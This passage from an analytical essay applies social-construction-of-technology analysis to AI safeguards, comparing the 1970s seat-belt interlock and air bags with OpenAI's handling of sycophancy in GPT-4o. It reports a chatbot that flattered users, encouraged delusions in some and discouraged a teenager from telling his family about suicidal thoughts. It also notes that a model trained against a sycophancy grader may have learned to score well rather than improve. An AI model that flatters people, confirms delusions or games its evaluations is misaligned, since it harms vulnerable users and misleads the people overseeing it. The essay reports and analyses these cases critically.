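The survey's main weakness is that it measured only perceived availability. A builder and a user may have had different tools in mind, or the same tool with a privacy page that only the builder could find. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that 80% of builders but only 66% of users reported having privacy information, and suggest that builders know where to look. Many respondents didn't know what their tool offered. For example, 121 of the 400 could not say whether it had independent audits, and the availability figures exclude these answers.

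Expertise could therefore explain the results about as well as power. Policymakers do not build AI tools, yet they were almost as satisfied as builders, and 68% of them knew of system cards. Comparing users with and without technical training could separate the two explanations. If trained users reported as many features as builders did, despite having no more say over the product than untrained users, expertise would be the better explanation. Smith and colleagues could reply that companies write for experts because experts do the designing. That is plausible, but testing it requires evidence of how companies made their decisions.

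The design of the questions may also explain part of the agreement between the groups. Respondents picked their goals from a fixed list and could call a feature important without giving anything up. Their priorities also changed with the task. When the chatbot had answered a question about the magnetic north pole, 12% of users put usage limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% when it had answered one about a headache.

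The survey makes a good case that wanting a safeguard is not enough for a group to get it, but a weaker case that power is the reason. The role of power is easier to see in a dispute where the decisions are on record.

### The seat-belt interlock

American car safety provides an example. From August 1973, new cars in the United States had to have either automatic protection, such as air bags, or an ignition interlock. Most manufacturers chose the interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front had fastened their seat belts.

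The seat-belt interlock raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study that observed drivers in six metropolitan areas. In 1974 models with the interlock, 59% wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. A second study, in 19 cities, found 67% belt use with the interlock. The effect then faded as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it.

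Drivers also complained, according to a history of the dispute by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by car insurers. By 19 October 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98% were hostile. Dealers said the device put off buyers, and the press ran stories about cars that would not start. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to forbid any rule requiring the interlock. President Gerald Ford signed the ban into law that October.

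So Congress abolished a safeguard that had roughly doubled belt use. Users did not clearly defeat it, since 400 letters is not many for a device fitted to most new cars. In an IIHS survey, at least 29% of drivers of 1974 cars named the interlock among the features they liked least, which is a large share but far smaller than the margin in the House.

Car manufacturers also opposed the rule. General Motors, Chrysler and others had asked NHTSA to drop it before the cars went on sale, fearing that faults would anger customers. During the debate in Congress, the heads of General Motors and Ford called for its repeal to hold down prices. Mother Jones (1977), a left-wing magazine, reported that some congressional staff believed Ford had written the amendment. This is weak evidence of who wrote it, because the staff were unnamed and the magazine was hostile to the industry, but the manufacturers'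 public campaign is not in doubt. The organised industry helped turn drivers' complaints into law.

Hardly anyone with power defended the interlock. Ford had developed it as an alternative to air bags. According to John Moss, the congressman who led the opposition to the amendment, the interlock rule came from White House intervention after a 1971 meeting between President Nixon and Henry Ford II. Moss made little effort to save the interlock. He, safety groups and insurers concentrated on a part of the amendment that threatened future air bag rules.

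### Why air bags lasted

Car manufacturers resisted air bags for much longer than drivers resisted the interlock. Retro Report, which makes news documentaries, says manufacturers considered air bags too expensive and too experimental. General Motors was a partial exception. At one point it planned to make air bags standard on its 1975 models, but it later cut those plans back sharply.

In the Supreme Court opinion *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, Justice Byron White (1983) counts about 60 official notices on the rule for automatic protection. The government imposed the rule, amended it, rescinded it, reimposed it and, in 1981, rescinded it again. By then manufacturers planned to meet the rule in about 99% of new cars with automatic belts, most of which people could detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule might no longer do much good.

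The insurer State Farm and an insurance trade association challenged that decision in court. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not adequately explained the decision and had to reconsider it. Because insurers pay for injuries, they had an interest in air bags. Allstate, another insurer, had advertised air bags, bought cars fitted with them and offered a 30% discount on part of the premium for such cars. Air bags had supporters with money, political contacts and the means to sue, but nobody had used such resources to save the interlock.

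In 1984 the government ordered manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, starting with the 1987 models. It might drop the requirement if enough states passed laws making people wear seat belts, so the industry lobbied hard for such laws. Too few states passed them in time. Manufacturers first fitted automatic belts, which proved cumbersome and unreliable, and then turned to air bags.

Customers had also begun to want air bags. Wetmore (2005), in *Monitoring Air Bag Performance*, attributes their spread in the late 1980s to marketing, popular demand and regulation. According to Mudgett, Congress then required air bags in every passenger vehicle built from September 1997. An analyst could not code this outcome as market selection alone.

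Air bags also survived evidence that they killed people. By November 1996, NHTSA had attributed the deaths of 20 adults and 30 children to them. The following spring, researchers found that air bags were killing 3.5 children for every one they saved, and some people demanded their removal. Engineers believed air bags still saved many lives overall. Manufacturers made some of the bags less powerful, and a national campaign told people to wear belts, sit at least ten inches from the bag and put children in the back.

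The campaign redefined the danger as partly a matter of where people sat. Wetmore's *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004) argues that whoever controlled the definition of risk had the advantage in choosing the solution and deciding who was responsible for it. This is closure by redefinition, or close to it, and it supports Bijker's view that meanings matter. But NHTSA and nearly every major car company, air bag supplier and insurer also backed the new definition. A few engineers with the same idea and no budget would have had much less success.

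An earlier dispute over warning labels shows how competition can block a safeguard that a whole industry wants. In the early 1990s, the manufacturers thought every car should carry an air bag warning, but none would add one voluntarily because each feared losing sales to a competitor that left it off. In 1992 their trade association asked NHTSA to require a label. Anthropic's argument about pausing has the same structure, except that no regulator could impose a pause on all its rivals.

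Wetmore has also studied the restraints of the 1970s as experiments in dividing responsibility between drivers, manufacturers and the government, according to an abstract in Legal History Blog's *Delegating to the Automobile* (2015). The interlock made drivers do something before every journey, which gave them a reason to fight it. Air bags put the work and the initial cost on manufacturers, who fought them. Both devices met resistance from the people they burdened, but only air bags had a wealthy group prepared to fight that resistance for years.

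Drivers' opinions, as well as power, may have mattered in both cases, against the interlock and for the air bag. An air bag stays out of sight until a crash, while the interlock could annoy a driver several times a day. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection to interlocks or compulsory belt laws by two to one. The history supports adding power to the map of meanings but not replacing the map with it, because an analyst who knew only how much influence drivers had in Congress would not have known which way they would use it.

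AI safeguards differ in the same way. An approval prompt interrupts the user much as the interlock did, and a programmer can often switch it off. A filter that rarely blocks harmless requests is more like an air bag, because most users never notice it. If the comparison holds, the prompt needs a powerful defender more than the filter does.

### Adding leverage to the map

Leverage is a group's power to change a safeguard through money, exit (taking its business elsewhere), veto, publicity or legal claims. A simple way to include leverage is to score each group's support for a safeguard from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour), multiply it by the group's leverage, and add up the results. The numbers below are invented.

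| Group | Support | Leverage | Support × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| Safety staff | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Sales staff | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Journalists | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | | −4 |

Without leverage, the total is +1, which suggests that the company will keep the safeguard. With leverage, it is −4, which suggests that the company will weaken or drop it. Each group's view is the same in both calculations, but the totals differ because the second is based on the assumption that users can hurt the company more than safety staff or journalists can.

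Another analyst could reasonably disagree with that assumption. Suppose she gives users a leverage of 2 instead of 3, because people who complain about a chatbot often go on using it. She gives sales staff 1 instead of 2, because nobody outside the company can see whether product staff listen to them. And she raises journalists from 1 to 2, because a lawsuit is likely to follow their stories. These three one-point changes bring the total to −4 + 2 − 1 + 4, or +1, so the map again suggests that the company will keep the safeguard.

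The available studies do not show which analyst is right. In about half of the cases he measured, Kireyev found no clear sign that refused users gave up sooner, which is a reason to give users less weight. But Xiao and colleagues found that only about one in ten reported incidents was followed by a change to the AI's design, which is a reason not to give journalists more weight. Neither result is enough to set a specific weight.

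An analyst who already knows what happened can therefore choose weights that produce the right answer, perhaps without meaning to. The map's predictions can be scored only if the analyst records the weights, and the evidence for each, before the outcome is known. It also helps to recalculate the total with every plausible set of weights. If the total is positive under some sets and negative under others, as it is here, the map does not yet predict anything.

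The groups can also overlap. If the sales staff object only because customers have complained to them, the calculation counts the same complaint twice. Removing the sales staff from the table changes the weighted total from −4 to −2.

Some kinds of power can't be scored and added to the rest. Once European law required a mark in ChatGPT's text, users' dislike of the mark could not keep it out of the EU, however high their score. If a chief executive can reject a safeguard outright, support from other groups matters only if it changes the executive's mind. An analyst should look for laws and vetoes first, and add up scores only where those laws and vetoes leave the company a choice.

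Each leverage score also needs a date, because a group's leverage can change. In early 2024, reporters had no leverage over Meta's written rules for its chatbots because they had not seen them. An analyst scoring the groups then could not have known that the rules would leak.

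## A full mapping: flattery in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

The limits on flattery in ChatGPT suit a full mapping because several groups gained or lost leverage within ten months, and an unusual number of insiders have described what happened. The dispute concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and most ChatGPT users talked to until August 2025. Critics thought it praised and agreed with people too readily, and many of its admirers liked it for much the same reason.

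OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy. Mapping requires a narrower safeguard, such as "OpenAI trains and tests ChatGPT's default model to limit flattery". A stricter version would cover every model that users can select in ChatGPT. The map covers the period from 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing a troublesome update, to early December 2026.

### The April update

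OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The main signal had limited sycophancy. The April update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal's influence.

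This can happen without anyone deciding to remove the safeguard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours the flattering answer.

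*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that one version of the update, known internally as HH, did best in trials with users, who preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. HH had also done well on safety evaluations, but the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it felt off.

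The accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. Three employees told the newspaper that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Either way, the company launched the update because users in the trials had liked it. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

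OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and one got it to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Journalists probably had little influence on this decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, mentioned on 30 April that several had contacted him about the story, but OpenAI had already withdrawn the update.

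According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, users were now getting a version with "more balanced behavior". That version was the March update, although Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the withdrawal removed the most obvious flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that Altman had criticised.

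On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if trials with users looked good. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts thought small improvements were possible, but that fully solving the flattery problem would require larger changes in how companies develop and train models.

### Signs of harm before the first lawsuit

OpenAI had received warnings in March, when Altman and other leaders got puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet looking for signs of psychological distress.

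Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using one of the company's models. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, thought this was risky, while some colleagues argued adults should be free to do what they wanted. In autumn 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

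The *Times* eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Allan Brooks, who recovered, had believed for almost a month that the fate of the world was in his hands, because the chatbot convinced him of it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of these conversations in an essay excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

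Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to report "a deeply troubling experience". After an automated exchange, the team told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. The team treated a report of psychological harm as a question of personal settings. One badly handled message doesn't establish company policy, but OpenAI later answered a much larger group with the same idea, that users can adjust the chatbot to suit themselves.

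### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the new model, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to score better with OpenAI's grader than it would with an independent judge.

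The company removed several older models at the same time, which surprised many customers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". That post got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that others said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did.

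Altman gave way within about a day. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding for how long. The model returned for paying users on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), but free users did not get it back.

OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and described them as "not flattery". The company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Futurism ran the same news under the headline *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*. OpenAI and Futurism disagreed about whether small compliments are good manners or the start of a return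 to sycophancy.

### Lawsuits and switched conversations

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. These conversations began before the HH update, so withdrawing it could not have dealt with the problem the parents described.

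The same day, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that, whichever model the user had chosen, ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

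Users of GPT-4o noticed when OpenAI began testing this in September. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions" and explained that the system switched models only temporarily, for individual messages. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked. OpenAI had returned GPT-4o to subscribers in August, but was now withholding it in some of the emotional conversations they valued it most for.

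On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are difficult to count.

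The size of the improvement depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance rose from 0.507 in August to 0.976 in October, and its mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926. Both tests used an AI grader and were designed to focus on cases where existing models did badly. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. This gain is smaller but more persuasive, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

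That month Turley also declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. Four employees told the *Times* that he described unprecedented competitive pressure and said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In August OpenAI had publicly said it did not aim to hold people's attention. The two positions are compatible, since a person can open ChatGPT daily and leave quickly, but the memo gave product staff a reason to make the model warmer when the company had reason to be careful because of the lawsuits.

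Seven more lawsuits added to the families' case on 6 November. They involved six adults and a teenager, and alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Remember Who Did What, a Japanese archive of corporate misconduct.

On 11 December, OpenAI changed its switching system again and stopped automatically sending difficult questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted this as a way to save money. An analyst should not code the change as the end of the safety switching, because the two systems used similar machinery for different purposes and the company could stop one and keep the other.

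### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and because newer models now offered what GPT-4o's admirers had wanted, including settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

A *Wall Street Journal* article republished by To Vima adds a third. People briefed on the decision said officials had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. The model had once been a commercial success, and staff credited it with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

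*OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, in the newsletter Sources, estimates that about 800,000 people lost the model. It applied the model's daily share of users to the number of weekly users, so the true number could be quite different. If 500,000 people had each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have received $120 million a year from them. But many of them presumably used other parts of the subscription and would not have cancelled.

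The 0.1% also reflects OpenAI's choices. By then only paying customers could use GPT-4o, so the figure excludes anyone who couldn't afford the subscription. Those who did pay had to select the model from a submenu for each new chat. Low usage is therefore poor evidence that people had lost interest.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". In October Altman had promised that paying adults would keep access, at least for now. Some users built their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI did not restore GPT‑4o this time.

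Business customers had an easier transition. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that developers can still use the retired models through the API. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that large organisations and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work.

### The groups before GPT-5

The table describes the groups as of 6 August 2025, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the first time. Most entries come from information that was public by then. Entries marked "inferred" are guesses based on the group's position.

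| Group | What GPT-4o meant to them | Problem they saw | Remedy they wanted | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users | A friend or confidant | None while they had it | None yet | Subscriptions, but in unknown numbers |
| Other users | A tool for questions and work | Praise they had not earned | Plainer answers | Public ridicule, which had worked in April |
| Safety staff and tone testers | A model that broke OpenAI's own rules | No launch test for sycophancy | The power to stop a launch | Advice, overruled in April; a promise in May |
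| Product staff | A popular default | User ratings that had misled them | Better tests and a choice of personalities | Control over updates and trials |
| Business customers | A part of their own products (inferred) | Sudden changes in behaviour (inferred) | Notice and stable versions (inferred) | Contracts and API spending |
| Journalists | A flatterer, and a danger to some people | Delusions that the chatbot encouraged | An explanation from OpenAI | Publicity |
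| Families and their lawyers | A cause of a relative's crisis (inferred) | Harm that OpenAI had not prevented (inferred) | Unknown | The ability to sue, not yet used |

The row for safety staff combines teams with different concerns. HH passed the safety evaluations, which mainly tested for misuse by malicious users, but the team in charge of tone had misgivings. An analyst who asked only the safety department about the April launch might have been told that everything was fine.

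Splitting the users into separate groups matters most, because a single row for "users" would make their demands look contradictory. In April, people who wanted a tool complained about too much praise, and in August, people who wanted a companion complained about too little.

Attached users would have been the easiest group to miss, because they had no complaint until OpenAI took the model away. Someone following the public argument about flattery in July 2025 would mostly have come across people who disliked it. But the fallout from Replika and the MIT study gave OpenAI, at least, reason to expect that some customers had become attached.

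Some evidence for the business row appeared after GPT-5 came out. A developer about to release a product with GPT-5 asked on the developer forum whether OpenAI's friendlier version would reach the API. The developer was annoyed that the model might change again, whatever its personality.

### Comparing the map with OpenAI's decisions

For each decision, the next table lists what the public knew beforehand and what the map would most naturally have suggested. Nobody wrote these suggestions down at the time, so they probably look better than real predictions would have.

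| Decision | New public information | Suggestion from the map | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of HH, 24–25 April 2025 | None | None possible | Launched it |
| Withdrawal of HH, 27–28 April | Users' ridicule | Withdraw it | Withdrew it, but restored another flattering version |
| Replacement of GPT-4o, 7 August | Reports of delusions | Make the default less flattering | Did so, and removed the older models too |
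| Return of GPT-4o, 8–12 August | Protests and cancellations | Restore it | Restored it for paying users |
| Safety switching, September | The Raine lawsuit | Protect people in distress | Switched models for sensitive messages |
| Retirement of GPT-4o, early 2026 | More lawsuits | Unclear | Removed it from ChatGPT but not the API |

The map best explains the withdrawal of HH. OpenAI's data showed that people who tried HH liked it and came back more often, so a company guided by usage alone would have kept it. But a vocal group who saw ChatGPT as a tool could embarrass OpenAI, and within three days their complaints outweighed the trial results. A simpler explanation is that any company will withdraw a product that people are laughing at. The map also shows who was laughing and why the trial missed them.

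The mapping also helps explain the return of GPT-4o, because it identifies who had leverage. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers, who could cancel, and not for free users, some of whom were presumably just as attached to it. But a wish to protect revenue would be enough to explain that decision, without any account of what the model meant to users.

Explaining why OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August hardly requires a map of social groups. OpenAI had a new model, and it retired GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 at the same time, though nobody had been protesting about flattery from those two. The reduction of sycophancy in GPT-5 is better evidence that the pressure in April had an effect, because OpenAI had promised then to test for the problem.

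Litigation explains the safety switching at least as well. OpenAI announced it a week after the Raines sued. But the company said the work was already under way, and GPT-5 had launched with a system for choosing between models, so OpenAI could hardly have built everything in that week. The lawsuit may have influenced when OpenAI announced the measure more than whether it developed it.

The 2026 retirement is hard to attribute because more than one cause could have produced it alone. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said that OpenAI should have acted faster, and lawyers in the cases credited their lawsuits with forcing the change. A California judge consolidated 13 of the suits in early February, after the announcement, though OpenAI had known about most of them for months. But most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, so it might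 have done the same without the lawsuits.

OpenAI's internal records could show which explanation is right. The lawsuits would explain little of GPT-4o's retirement if the company had planned to retire every model whose daily use fell below some threshold. They would explain more if staff proposed keeping GPT-4o and lawyers objected. The decision to leave it in the API doesn't show which explanation is right, because business customers wanted continuity and the lawsuits mostly concerned people using ChatGPT.

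On the map, the outcome depends on how much weight an analyst gives the families compared with attached users. In January 2026, an analyst could reasonably have given either group more weight, especially since OpenAI had not yet published the 0.1% figure.

### Two attempts at closure

OpenAI's withdrawal of HH came close to rhetorical closure. The company announced that it had restored balanced behaviour, and the ridicule died down. But the March version remained in use, and in August the latest GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its replacement. As with the Facile bicycle, the announcement did more to change people's beliefs about the danger than to reduce it. Stories of delusions and the first lawsuit later reopened the dispute.

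Altman tried something similar in mid-October 2025, when he said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. This time the company had made a measurable improvement. The families did not accept that the problem was over, and seven of the lawsuits came three weeks later.

OpenAI also tried to redefine the problem, from whether a chatbot should tell people what they want to hear to how warm each user would like it to be. In its first explanation, in April 2025, the company said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million people. By January 2026 it was offering a choice of tones, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, in place of GPT-4o.

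This could satisfy both people who want plain answers and people who want company. But it doesn't address the original objection, because a chatbot can disagree with someone or confirm a delusion in either a warm or a cool tone. The people most at risk may also be the most likely to choose the warmest setting. Closure by redefinition therefore seems to have worked for many ordinary users, partly worked for GPT-4o's admirers, and failed for the families, who regard the harm as a defect in the product.

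OpenAI has since continued in both directions. In May 2026 it made the default model more personal, which could increase people's reliance on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). It has also added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that in internal tests of ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. In this respect the safeguard resembles an air bag, whereas switching models interrupted people in the middle of a conversation.

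As of December 2026, the dispute remains open, mainly in the courts. In July, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described the Raine case as bringing sycophancy before a jury. Later that month, a man with bipolar disorder sued over GPT-4o, which he says encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*, 2026). Eight US states sued over harm to children on 14 October, according to Remember Who Did What. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Retiring a model does not end claims about what it did, and a judgment could still require changes to its successors.

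The outcome depends on how the safeguard is defined. If it is the limit on flattery in the default model, it was "weakened" in April 2025 but "kept" over the whole window, a code based largely on OpenAI's own figures. If it covers every model in ChatGPT, it was "kept for some customers only" from August 2025 to February 2026, and paying customers were the ones without it. The cause column should list the market, the threat of legal liability and, for April, a technical failure in training. No law appears to have required the limit itself.

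### What only hindsight makes decisive

OpenAI had good trial results for HH and a vague objection from its Model Behavior team. It is hard to judge how much weight the objection deserved at the time, even though it now looks like a warning that any sensible manager would have heeded. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and we don't know how often testers had disliked a version that then caused no trouble. The more often they had, the less information their objection to HH carried, and the more excuse OpenAI had for releasing it.

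Krueger's concerns about Replika are a similar case. She later said some of the harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which had studied the subject and could have developed tests sooner. But it is less useful for explaining the sequence of events, because the same warning was available when OpenAI launched HH, when it removed GPT-4o and when it brought GPT-4o back.

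The emails that reached Altman in March also seem more significant now that the *Times* has connected them with hospital admissions and deaths. A chief executive with hundreds of millions of users presumably receives many strange messages. But even in March, an analyst could have noted that OpenAI had no system for finding out how many more people were having such conversations.

When Altman said on 8 August that usage would decide GPT-4o's future, he identified the measure OpenAI would cite but did not predict the model's retirement. His remark would have been just as accurate if a million subscribers had gone on using GPT-4o and OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI could also influence usage by deciding who was allowed to use the model and how hard it was to find.

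## Testing whether the map predicts anything

Anyone who maps the GPT-4o dispute today knows that OpenAI retired the model, which can influence how much weight they give to its admirers. A fair test of the method needs maps drawn before anyone knows the outcome. It also needs to compare the maps' predictions with those of a simple rule, because a map that takes weeks to draw is worth the trouble only if it predicts better.

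### How a map can fit any outcome

An explanation is circular if the analyst infers a group's power from the outcome that this power is supposed to explain. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, an analyst could say that a company with many other customers was able to refuse. If Anthropic had accepted, the analyst could have used the same map to say, just as plausibly, that a customer with so much money and legal power was bound to get its way. If the map can explain either outcome equally well, the outcome gives us no reason to trust it.

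Pinch and Bijker made a similar complaint about historians of technology, who often treated an artefact's success as its own explanation. Many histories of plastics begin with Bakelite's excellent properties. Yet for about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, hardly anyone recognised it as a marvellous material, and its prospects worsened during the First World War. In 1918 sellers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, an ingredient of Bakelite, and the plastic became cheap enough to compete with celluloid.

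Crediting Bakelite's success to powerful supporters instead of its properties does not improve the explanation if the only evidence of their power is that Bakelite succeeded. The phenol also shows a limit on any forecast, since even a perfect map of the groups in 1917 would probably have missed it.

Klein and Kleinman object to Bijker's view of technology and society as a "seamless web", because an analyst who accepts it can't separate causes from effects. They agree that technology and society shape each other over time, but suggest stopping the process at a chosen moment and asking what is affecting what. In a map of AI safeguards, a cut-off date marks that moment.

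### Making a prediction that can fail

The analyst picks the cut-off date and draws the map using only sources from before it. The map lists the groups, what the safeguard means to each, and how much leverage each has, with evidence for every entry. The analyst then predicts which of the six outcomes will occur by a stated date, and another person codes the result.

Each source needs two dates, one for when it was written and one for when the public could first read it. The messages in which Meta's employees discussed parental controls date from 2024, but outsiders could not read them until January 2026. Using them in a map "as of 2024" would give the method information that no outside forecaster had at the time.

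Dating the sources does not completely remove hindsight bias. Someone who knows that GPT-4o's flattery led to lawsuits will notice an old warning about flattery and overlook others that came to nothing. The safest remedy is to map disputes that are still open.

A prediction is more informative with a probability attached. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An analyst who gives a filter an 80% chance of being kept scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the company keeps it, and 0.64 if the company drops it. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so an analyst who is often confident and wrong will do worse than that.

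### Earlier attempts to look ahead with SCOT

At least one research project has used SCOT to forecast. In *Environmental indicators for buildings*, Dammann (2004) asked whether people in the Danish building sector could agree on a common way to measure a building's environmental effects. He interviewed members of the main groups and held workshops with them, which he called a "social laboratory", to anticipate the arguments they would have in a real negotiation.

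Dammann found four technological frames:

- Professional clients and building managers mainly wanted a good public image, and figures they could explain to their customers.
- Engineers and scientific developers wanted life-cycle assessment, which adds up a building's effects from the production of its materials to its demolition.
- Architects worried about their design freedom and preferred checklists of concrete measures.
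- Residents and other laypeople wanted something simple that matched what they could see and feel at home.

He concluded that all four groups were very unlikely to agree in the near future, and described three scenarios. In "Postmodern Relations", they keep using different systems. In "Science goes public", the clients and increasingly the laypeople accept a simplified form of life-cycle assessment, while the architects stay outside the agreement. In "Keep it simple", everyone except the scientists settles on checklists. Dammann and Elle published the forecast in a journal article, *Environmental indicators* (2006).

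Later Danish law allows a rough check. Since 1 January 2023 the building regulations have required a life-cycle carbon calculation for most new heated buildings, according to *Current Danish Legislation*, and set limits for larger ones. *Klimapåvirkning fra nybyggeri* (2023) traces the limits to a government strategy for sustainable construction. The first limit was 12 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre a year, for buildings over 1,000 square metres. *Denmark phases in stricter CO₂ emissions rules for building sector* reports that in July 2025 Denmark extended the limits to almost all new buildings over 150 square metres and lowered the average to 7.1 kilograms.

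Life-cycle assessment therefore prevailed, as in Dammann's scenario "Science goes public". But it prevailed through legislation, not the agreement he had described, and the legal limits cover only greenhouse gases, while his scenario covered a broad range of effects. The limits also apply per square metre, as in "Keep it simple". Dammann had named legal demands as one way to make architects use life-cycle assessment, but he did not predict that the government would impose them.

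The forecast can't be scored, because Dammann gave the scenarios no dates or probabilities, and one of them was that nothing much would change. He also acknowledged that he belonged to the scientific frame, and he preferred the scenario in which it prevailed.

Elle, Dammann and colleagues (2010), in *Learning from the social construction of environmental indicators*, argue that using SCOT during development could bridge some of the communication gaps between professions, but that the researcher then becomes a participant. This is a problem for testing predictions, because a workshop that helps two groups agree also changes the outcome the researcher is trying to forecast.

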